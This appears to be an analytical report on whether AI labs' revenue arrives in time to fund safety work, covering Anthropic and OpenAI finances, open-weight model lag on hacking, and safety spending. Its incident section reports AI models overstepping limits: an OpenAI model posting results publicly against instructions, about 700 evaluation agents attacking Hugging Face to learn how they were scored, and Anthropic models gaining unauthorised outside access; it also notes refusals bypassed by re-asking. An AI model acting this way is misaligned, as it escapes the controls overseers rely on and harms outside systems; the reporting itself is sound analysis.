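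In the first three rows, the hazard date and the date of sale are the same, mostly because labs announce a model's rating at launch. By then they have already trained the model, tested it and built the safeguards, so the hazard must have existed earlier. If Anthropic had used Opus 4 internally for six weeks before its launch, as it did with Mythos Preview before the limited release, the hazard date would move to early April 2025. The calculations below use the published dates, so they slightly understate the delay between hazard and revenue.

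### Anthropic's funding gap

From the start of 2023 to the end of March 2025, Anthropic recognised about $0.80 billion of revenue. That was less than the $0.94 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure, not counting salaries, in the first three months of 2025 alone.

The shortfall grew after the company activated ASL-3. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at $2.5 billion and compute and infrastructure costs at $4.4 billion. Tully calculates that in the last quarter of the year Anthropic still collected only 67 cents in sales for each dollar it spent on infrastructure. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion for all of 2025.

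The next table applies the test R ≤ H − D to ASL-3 and to Mythos Preview. It measures the funding gap to January 2026, the start of the first quarter when revenue exceeded the compute bill, and to April 2026, the start of the first quarter with an operating profit. Using the first day of each quarter favors Anthropic, since the true gaps could be up to three months longer.

| Hazard and lead time | Money needed by | Anthropic's revenue around then | Gap until revenue exceeded compute costs | Gap until operating profit |
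|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, 2 months | March 2025 | $370 million in the quarter | 10 months | 13 months |
| ASL-3, 2 years | May 2023 | $41 million in the year | 32 months | 35 months |
| ASL-3, 4 years | May 2021 | – | 56 months | 59 months |
| Mythos Preview, 2 months | December 2025 | $2.0 billion in the quarter | 1 month | 4 months |
| Mythos Preview, 2 years | February 2024 | $386 million in the year | 23 months | 26 months |
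| Mythos Preview, 4 years | February 2022 | – | 47 months | 50 months |

Every gap is positive, so on both marks the revenue came late for every kind of work. First sales are a much easier mark to meet. Anthropic had paying customers in 2023, well before it needed money for a filter that takes two months to build. But first sales mean very little for the work that takes two years. A hypothetical team of a hundred safety researchers, at $500,000 each per year, would have cost $50 million a year, more than Anthropic's entire 2023 revenue.

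The parts of Anthropic's ASL-3 work had very different lead times. The filters on dangerous requests are AI classifiers that Anthropic trained on artificial examples, and it said it could retrain them quickly when someone found a way past them. The security work involved more than a hundred controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the model's parameters and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. The parameters are a very large file, so these limits give the company time to notice an attempted theft. Anthropic called the limits preliminary when it announced them and expected to tighten them over time.

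Two years is a reasonable guess for how long the security work takes. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy, which already outlined an ASL-3 level, in September 2023 and activated the ASL-3 protections twenty months later. We can't tell how much of that time went into building them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic started preparing the protections before it had a model that needed them. A lab should start early if lead times are long, but this also means that Anthropic paid for the work while it was losing money.

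Investors provided the difference. Sacra records that Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 for initial research into reliable and steerable AI. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both also give money to charities that work on AI risk. By coincidence, a four-year research programme would have had to start that same month to be ready for ASL-3. The money for such a programme arrived in time, but it came from investors willing to pay before Anthropic had anything to sell.

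The commercial argument is stronger for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had about $2 billion of revenue in the last quarter of 2025, when a two-month project for that model would have needed money. The argument is stronger still for the filters that later allowed Anthropic to sell Fable 5. Anthropic says it improved them over the few months before the June launch, and its first quarter with an operating profit ran from April to June, so it could have paid for them from its own earnings.

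Those earnings mostly came from other models. Fable 5 was on sale for only 22 of the quarter's 91 days, and for the first two weeks subscribers could use it at no extra cost. So for short projects in the spring of 2026, the overlap between model generations seems to have worked as defenders of the commercial route describe.

The gaps are smaller for Mythos Preview because the table uses the same revenue dates in every row, so any later hazard has a smaller gap. They aren't evidence that Anthropic's funding had become better planned. If Anthropic had stayed profitable from April 2026 onwards, its profits would have come in time for two-year work on hazards that appeared from April 2028. It didn't stay profitable, and the next hazard may come much sooner. Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Rijo reports that this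 warning rests on internal estimates and on expectations for future models. If Anthropic met the threshold in November 2026, two-year work would have needed money in November 2024, 17 months before the first profitable quarter began.

### OpenAI's funding gap

OpenAI looks better than Anthropic on sales but worse on profit. It has sold access to its models since 2020. Work with a two-year lead time would have needed funding in February 2024 to be ready for the cybersecurity rating of February 2026. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.70 billion, nearly ten times Anthropic's, and the hypothetical team of a hundred researchers would have cost a little over 1% of that.

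OpenAI fails stricter tests by a wide margin. Its revenue did not cover its non-research costs in either 2024 or 2025, so by that test the gap for the same two-year work is at least 23 months. The company hopes to make a profit by 2030. If it does so in January of that year, the gap for two-year work would be six and a half years for the biology rating of July 2025, almost six years for the cybersecurity rating, and more than five years for Astra, the model it rated Critical in September 2026. Even a filter that takes two months would have needed money between three and a half and almost five years before the first profit, depending on the rating.

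Despite these gaps, OpenAI could easily have afforded a large safety programme in 2024 if it had made one a priority, because investors were covering its losses. It could have kept paying for the programme only as long as those investors kept funding the company.

In 2023, Anthropic's sales were too small to pay for much. OpenAI had enough revenue for safety work in 2024, but that work had to compete with research and growth for money at a company that was spending more than it earned. OpenAI looks worse when measured by profit, although it could have paid for two-year safety work from sales when Anthropic could not. Sales at the required date are a better guide than profit to the narrow question of whether a lab had money from customers when it needed it.

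### Incidents before a sale

Several of the incidents that labs disclosed in 2026 involved no customers. Some occurred with the long-running model that OpenAI paused and later restored to limited use. OpenAI had announced in about May 2026 that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI published its account of the failures on 20 July, some staff had had access again for several weeks.

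One of the failures had effects outside the company. Staff had told the model to report an experiment's results only on an internal channel, but it also posted them to a public software site. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public competition cite the method. This did no damage, but OpenAI could not take the information back, and the same would have been true of dangerous information.

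The breach of Hugging Face during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 was much more serious. In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) had communicated on an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. As far as METR could tell, they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

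Anthropic has had similar trouble. Its prospectus disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing, as Nolan reports. In its account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also described a few problematic actions by early internal versions, and flaws in its safety processes that the 24-hour review had missed and that it found only after staff had begun to use the model.

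These incidents support the critics' point about timing. Filters on customers' requests and bans on abusive accounts would not have prevented any of them, because there were no customers. Better isolation and monitoring would have been useful, and a lab has to build those before it runs the test.

The evidence that a lack of revenue caused the control failures is weaker. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a quarter when OpenAI earned $10 billion from its other models. Better isolation for an evaluation probably takes weeks or months to build, and it costs very little by comparison. OpenAI had the money in time to do this work, but its controls still failed. A lab can also fail to foresee a problem, or decide to run a test before its controls are ready, and earlier sales would not have prevented either mistake.

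### Misuse by paying customers

The order is different when customers misuse a model, because the lab is paid before the hazard arises or at about the same time. The best available measure is Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Those customers paid Anthropic at least twice as much in those nine months as all its customers had paid from the start of 2023 to March 2025.

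According to Sacra, the figure covers breaches of Anthropic's commercial terms as well as its usage policy, so a company that resold access without permission might count alongside a criminal who used Claude to plan an attack. The estimate also counts a customer's payments, even though a large customer may have broken a rule in only a small part of its use, but it leaves out anyone Anthropic did not catch.

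Still, it shows that enforcement can be expensive. The $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion is more than the company's $1.26 billion operating loss for the same nine months. If Anthropic had turned all these customers away at the start, it would have lost that revenue and saved only the cost of serving them. A lab that depends on sales to fund its safety work therefore has a reason to be slow to look for violations, at least when the harm falls on other people. Anthropic did look and published the result, which counts in its favour. Its lawyers may also have insisted on publishing it, since a company that sells shares to the public has to warn buyers about risks to its revenue.

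For this kind of hazard, the test R ≤ H − D is easy to pass when measured by first sales, and not very informative. It is more useful to compare the launch date with the date the safeguards were ready. Anthropic waited for its safeguards before selling a Mythos-class model to everyone, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. By launch, outside testers had tried and failed to find a general way around the safeguards, although Anthropic said the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

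### How far the dates could be wrong

All three formal ratings in the table of models were precautionary, so each may date a hazard too early. Someone could reasonably conclude from OpenAI's biology test scores that its models were dangerous, or that they weren't yet. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the same High rating for biology as its other recent models. In a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures, all the models OpenAI compared did worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. In a virology test, all of them beat the median expert's 22%.

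Small differences between models can also affect the date at which a capability is rated dangerous. OpenAI kept GPT-5.2-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.3-Codex, below High in cybersecurity because it did not work consistently enough. On the web-application test OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. Both scored the same on the hacking puzzles. With slightly different pass marks, OpenAI might have given the High rating to an earlier model or waited for a later one.

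Tests can also miss abilities, which makes a hazard date too late. The hacking puzzles follow attack routes that someone planned in advance, and the web-application test covers only one type of software. The simulated network, however, has no defenders, so success there may exaggerate what the model could do against a real target. OpenAI acknowledges all of this and treats a pass on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High rating. More worryingly, OpenAI learned from incidents during ordinary internal use that its long-running model would work around restrictions, after the tests had failed to reveal it.

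Labs also choose much of what they disclose. OpenAI's account of the long-running model omits when the company paused it, so outsiders can tell only that it was before July. Anthropic reported its models' break-ins in a share prospectus, which its private competitors don't have to write. The dates in the table come from two companies that publish a good deal. METR found that three of the twelve companies it compared had set no capability thresholds. If one of those three built a dangerous model, it would have no rating to announce. A lab with no reported incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

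This uncertainty does not change the result for long projects. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it said it might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Thirteen months later, at the launch of Fable 5, it instead described models of that class as a substantial risk in the hands of malicious users, and was no longer sure that its narrow biology filter was enough. Even a sceptic who considers the earlier ratings too cautious should therefore accept a hazard date of June 2026. Using that date reduces the gap between need and first profit from 13 months to zero for a filter that takes two months to build, but the gap is still 22 months for work that takes two years.

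## How fast dangerous capabilities become cheap to copy

Other developers usually catch up with a dangerous model within months, and some release theirs as open-weight models that anyone can download. In 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose parameters are kept private, in hacking ability. Safety work therefore has a second deadline, because a lab's filters and account bans stop protecting people once an attacker can get the same ability from a model that has neither.

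### Two opposite cost trends

The cost of training a record-setting model is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. Labs have increased training compute about fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing five by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, so cheaper chips have offset only a small part of the extra computing.

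Because labs reuse their chips, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of a single model by spreading the price of the hardware over its working life. They also accounted for energy, cloud rental prices and staff. They found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Labs' total computing bills are also growing, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

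The price of using an existing ability is falling even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the price of running a whole benchmark and reaching a given score. For frontier models, that price fell five- to tenfold a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. An older Epoch AI study found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it tracked the price per token (a word fragment that models read or write). Price per token can mislead because a model with cheap tokens may use far more of them.

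Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example of falling costs on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. Developers cut costs by training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and using better software and chips.

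If the first model able to do some task costs $50,000 per attempt, the cost falls to $500 after two years if prices drop tenfold a year, and to $2,000 if they drop fivefold. Costs for real tasks may not follow the benchmark trend this closely. Epoch warns that small imitation models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

Training a new model to a known level also gets cheaper. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, an estimate it labels speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released less than six months later, scores almost as well on Epoch's general index with about a eleventh of the compute. A standard formula turns this into money:

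cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved) × rental price

Kimi K2.5's final training run cost about $15 million, using Denain and Wu's mid-range values for Chinese labs (chips running at a quarter of peak speed, at $2.25 per chip-hour). Their full ranges give $7 million to $33 million.

### Why followers can spend less

The final training run accounts for only a small part of research compute spending. The share was about a tenth at OpenAI, and Denain and Wu found shares of 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Frontier researchers have many plausible ideas and can't tell in advance which will work at scale, so they test them on small models and then on larger ones before committing to an expensive run. Failed jobs and chips that sit idle between experiments add to the cost.

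A follower can skip some of this because the leader has already shown what works. The follower's researchers can read publications, pick up rumours, study how the leader's model behaves, or train their own model on its answers. Even knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to spend.

If followers save on experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, though that figure is too low because the calculation still counts video research in the total. The data cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they can't settle whether followers save on experiments.

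OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Z.ai spent $216 million, about 4% as much, in the year to June 2025. Z.ai's GLM-4.6, from September 2025, scores about the same on Epoch's index as o3-mini, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The comparison somewhat overstates Z.ai's efficiency, since OpenAI's $5 billion also paid for stronger models and for research with no immediate product.

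### How far behind open-weight models are

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results, and an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations.

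That is a generous test. If the open-weight model's central score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag, of about seven months, because the frontier has been advancing by 14 points a year.

Another method measures the time from when a closed model first crosses a given benchmark score to when an open-weight model does. In 2026 it gave lags of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

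The two methods can give different lags even from the same scores, because the clock measures how long a lead lasted, while looking back measures how long ago the frontier was at the open model's level. GPT-5 reached 150 on the ECI on 7 August 2025, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026, so a clock set at 150 would show a lag of more than eight months. But closed models did not pass 151.6 until Gemini 3 Pro arrived on 18 November 2025, so looking back from Kimi K2.6 gives a lag of five months, even under the stricter version of Epoch's rule.

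Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones, and that closed labs sometimes hold back their best models. Both would make the four-month estimate too low.

More recent figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that several leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

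### Measurements of hacking and biology

A general index may not track a particular dangerous ability. A model could catch up in mathematics and coding, for instance, while remaining poor at long cyberattacks. The best direct measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

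AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. Z.ai's free model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity.

GLM-5.2 was further behind on longer attacks. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stops partway lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

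In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a similar lag on a version of the ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. The leading open-weight model on that index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

A lag of a few months can still leave a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In July, CAISI and AISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Closed models made one of their largest jumps in April, with Mythos Preview and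 GPT-5.5. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump as quickly.

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. This is a single second-hand report, and it doesn't give a separate lag for biology.

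Researchers also disagree about whether followers are catching up faster. The general lag that Epoch measured grew slightly, while the hacking lag that AISI measured shrank. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open-weight developers took half as long in each era as in the one before to match that era's first closed model. This trend rests on only three eras, and the result depends on which models and benchmarks represent each one.

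### How long premium sales last

Suppose a lab discovers a dangerous hacking ability in its new model at month 0 and starts selling the model at month 3. At month 7, a free model of equal ability appears. These intervals are realistic. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the company put a model of that class on general sale, and GLM-5.2 took four months to match GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks.

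For those four months, the lab can charge a premium because nobody offers the same ability for free. If the premium brings in $100 million of gross profit a month, the total is $400 million.

Suppose the lab waits another three months before selling. If followers need access to the model, perhaps to train on its answers, the free copy also arrives three months later and the lab still gets four months of premium sales. If they are working from published research and their own experiments, the copy still arrives at month 7, leaving one month of premium sales. In general, if the copy is delayed by a share *s* of the lab's delay, premium sales last 4 − 3(1 − *s*) months.

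| Release plan | Sales begin | Free copy arrives | Premium sales last | Premium gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | Month 3 | Month 7 | 4 months | $400 million |
| Three-month delay, copy equally late (*s* = 1) | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months | $400 million |
| Three-month delay, copy half as late (*s* = 0.5) | Month 6 | Month 8.5 | 2.5 months | $250 million |
| Three-month delay, copy no later (*s* = 0) | Month 6 | Month 7 | 1 month | $100 million |

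We can't determine *s* from the measured lags, because they start from public releases. Distillation and the spread of ideas through papers and rumours suggest that it is above zero and below one, respectively.

The delay changes what the sales can pay for. Defences against the free copy have to be ready when it arrives, so H is now month 7. With no extra delay, a two-month project needs funding by month 5, and the lab has earned $200 million from the premium by then. If the lab delays and the copy still arrives at month 7, sales begin a month too late to fund that project. An 18-month security upgrade would have needed funding at month −11 in either case, almost a year before anyone discovered the ability, so only money from earlier products or investors could have paid for it.

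### Who pays once the copy is free

After month 7, the lab can still filter its own customers' requests, but an attacker can switch to the copy. AISI notes that users who have a model's weights can often remove its trained refusals, and that nobody can withdraw weights once others have downloaded them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

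Attacks with such models are cheap. A working attack on the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3 costs roughly $1,000, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026). If that price followed the general trend, it would be $100 to $200 a year later.

The developer of an open-weight model may earn money by running the model for customers, but it earns nothing from people who run the weights on their own machines. It can still pay for some precautions. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. After the release, most of the cost of finding flaws, installing fixes and dealing with break-ins falls on the people who maintain software and the organisations that use it. None of the leading lab's revenue reaches them unless the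 lab or a government arranges it.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that after a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026, more people and resources went into repairs, and emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working. It is hard to tell how much of the extra work came from open-weight models, since closed models can find flaws too. Epoch's polls found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, but the last poll came before the October wave.

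### Why copying has not ended leaders' income

Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly and its compute costs per dollar of revenue fell sharply in the first half of 2026, even though open-weight models were only about four months behind. This suggests that a free copy does not wipe out the leader's sales. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching a run rate of $1 billion, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025.

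Customers stayed even though the alternatives were much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. Businesses may be paying for reliability, support or performance on the hardest few tasks, none of which benchmark scores measure well.

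Leading labs also replace their own models quickly. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 after about three months. Going by Raschka's dates, Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days. If a lab releases a better model every three months and followers need four months to match each one, the lab always has a model to sell that has no free equivalent.

Anthropic is only one company, and its market was growing very fast, so its revenue might have grown even faster without the copies. Its price cuts and discounts in the third quarter suggest that competition had begun to matter. To stay ahead, a lab must also pay for training runs whose cost rises 3.5-fold a year, and each new model may bring a new dangerous ability, with its own month 0.

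## What was spent on safety, and when

The public record of safety spending consists mostly of promises, staff counts and outside estimates. OpenAI promised a large amount of computing power for safety work two years before its first hazardous model, and reportedly delivered little of it. By late 2026 donors had pledged far more than in 2023, but most of that money was not yet available. It is unclear whether the labs' own safety spending rose with their revenue, because the available figures rarely measure the same thing.

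### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining group of about 25 people.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed about six people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a share of the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could request more between revisions, but senior managers routinely turned this team down. The New Yorker later found that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according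 to Tech Brew.

OpenAI's promise was worded so loosely that it is hard to prove the company broke it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, the team's 1% to 2% was on schedule, and OpenAI has until July 2027 to provide the remainder. In a 2024 letter, OpenAI also described the promise as a commitment to AI safety, without tying it to Superalignment, which would mean that the promise still applied after the team ended.

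The promise was also for a share of a fixed amount of computing, while OpenAI's total was growing quickly. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, about as fast as its computing bill has grown, using 5% of the fixed amount each year would have taken 5% of the company's compute in the first year, only 0.2% in the fourth, and about 0.5% over all four years. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise in full while using a rapidly shrinking share of its computing on the problem.

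However, a two-year project that started in July 2023 would have finished just in time, because OpenAI first rated a model High in biology in July 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Between 1% and 2% of that is $50 million to $100 million a year, and 5% is $250 million. Investors were covering the company's losses, so it could have paid any of these amounts.

Kahn's sources disagreed about why the team was short of compute. Five said its access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the shortage went back to the team's first days. When Leike left, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Serving customers may well have competed with the team's experiments for chips, since a chip can't do both at once, but nobody has shown which products got the chips that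 the team was refused.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company would focus more on testing the models it was developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That shifted the effort towards work with short lead times. Superalignment had published one notable experiment, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and a source told Kahn that a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. A lab can restore a compute budget in one quarter, but rebuilding a team like this would probably take much longer.

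### Counts of staff and publications

The labs' accounts have no line for safety, so outsiders have tried to measure it in other ways. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and compared investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money that makes models more powerful. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the numbers as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three.

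At the $500,000 per person per year assumed earlier for a hypothetical safety team, OpenAI's 200 people would cost $100 million a year, about 0.5% of its research spending in 2025. The true share is higher, because this estimate leaves out their computing and anyone who works on safety only part of the time. Mentat also points out that the count comes without a definition of safety. The count covers a single moment, so it can't show whether the share was rising or falling.

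*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, all dated up to the end of 2025. An AI model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, and the analysis then counted each item as safety or not. A regression turned these counts into a smooth trend for each company.

The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic. This is the opposite of what their reputations suggest, although their margins of error overlap or nearly do. The author concluded that Anthropic's standing as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023.

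This conclusion is doubtful because the count missed Anthropic's separate site for alignment research, where it puts many of its safety papers. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work there over time, safety's share of its main blog would fall even if the amount of safety work didn't.

The other objection is that labs publish safety results fairly freely but publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable. A lab might finish 100 projects in a year, ten of them on safety, and publish eight of those ten but only twelve of the other ninety. Safety would then make up 40% of its publications but 10% of its work. If the lab did the same work the next year but published twenty more posts about its products, safety's share of its publications would fall to 20%. Anthropic's main blog may have changed in this way as its coding tools became popular, a possibility the author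 also raised.

The count also treats a short blog post and a year-long project as equal. The author calls the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices, a much better version of the exercise. But a well-run lab could earn a good grade on a small budget, because the grades measure how well a company does rather than how much it spends.

### What counts as safety spending

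The answer also depends on which costs count as safety spending. Anthropic's filters on hacking and biology requests protect the public. They also protect its revenue, because the company would not put Fable 5 on general sale without them. A study of how a future model might hide its goals is safety work too, but may have no product use for years. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) groups its safety and interpretability research with activities that have both a public benefit and "for-profit value", and gives this as the reason for keeping them inside the company.

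As a lab grows, its computing bill for filters and monitors rises with use, but its research budget may not. If a lab spends 2% of revenue on filters and monitors and a fixed $30 million a year on safety research with no product use, its total safety spending rises from $50 million to $230 million when revenue grows from $1 billion to $10 billion. Its managers could truthfully say that safety spending had more than quadrupled, even though none of the increase went to research.

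The second figure matters more for the argument that sales pay for safety. A company that cared only about profit would still buy the filters if it could not sell without them. Only the spending that such a company would not make needs explaining, and outsiders cannot separate it from the rest.

Some of the most expensive precautions never appear as spending because their cost is lost revenue, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Outside evaluators cost much less than months of lost sales. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus commits Anthropic to placing such evaluators inside the company unilaterally, but makes any broader slowdown depend on the rest of the industry joining in.

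### Money from outside the labs

Philanthropists were paying for AI safety before any frontier lab had meaningful sales. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, created by the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. That total includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI, so the amount for safety is much smaller. In 2025 the couple moved their stake in Anthropic into a non-profit to avoid profiting from it personally.

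Governments and the labs' own charitable bodies began committing money to safety later. The table lists the main public commitments in chronological order, with OpenAI's promise of compute for comparison.

| Announced | Who | Amount | Use or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | UK government | £100 million | Started the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% of the compute it had secured, over four years | Superalignment reportedly got 1% to 2% |
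| July 2025 | The Alignment Project, led by the UK institute | About £15 million | Grants to outside researchers |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI | $25 billion | Shared between health and "AI resilience" |
| October 2026 | Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, about $74 billion | No timetable, and purposes still open |
| October 2026 (in the prospectus) | Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, about $112 billion | Not binding, and not yet possible to sell |

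Britain's April 2023 funding came early enough for two-year research projects to help with the models of mid-2025, and it did not depend on any company's sales. The Alignment Project, which funds research into keeping AI systems under human control, opened in the same month that OpenAI first rated a model High, so its results could help only with later models.

The three later amounts are roughly 200 to 900 times the British £100 million, but only an unknown part of them is for safety. Anthropic suggests that its fund might make large donations to traditional charities or pay money directly to particular groups of people, and its main example is workers who lose out to AI. The company's smaller gifts have also mostly gone to causes other than safety. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship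 at non-profits and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. The only listed item concerning AI safeguards is $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for them.

### When the founders' and employees' money can be used

Shares in a private company are hard to turn into salaries for researchers, because the owner usually has to wait until the company arranges a sale. A charity that receives the shares has the same problem. A stock market listing provides daily buyers and a public price. But the banks that run a listing normally require insiders to sign a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down.

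Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Canelakes reports that most holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days from 18 November, which would end in mid-May 2027, or sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, although they can sell a portion after about 180. Pollard adds that many employees can't even give away most of their shares before the spring.

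These dates can be tested in the same way as revenue. A two-year project to build the ASL-3 protections of May 2025 needed money by May 2023. Employees' shares will become available about 48 months after that date, and the last of the founders' shares about 54 months after it, compared with 35 months for Anthropic's first operating profit. Even if the hazard came in November 2026, a two-year project would have needed money by November 2024, which is 30 months before the employees' shares become available and 36 months before the last of the founders' shares do.

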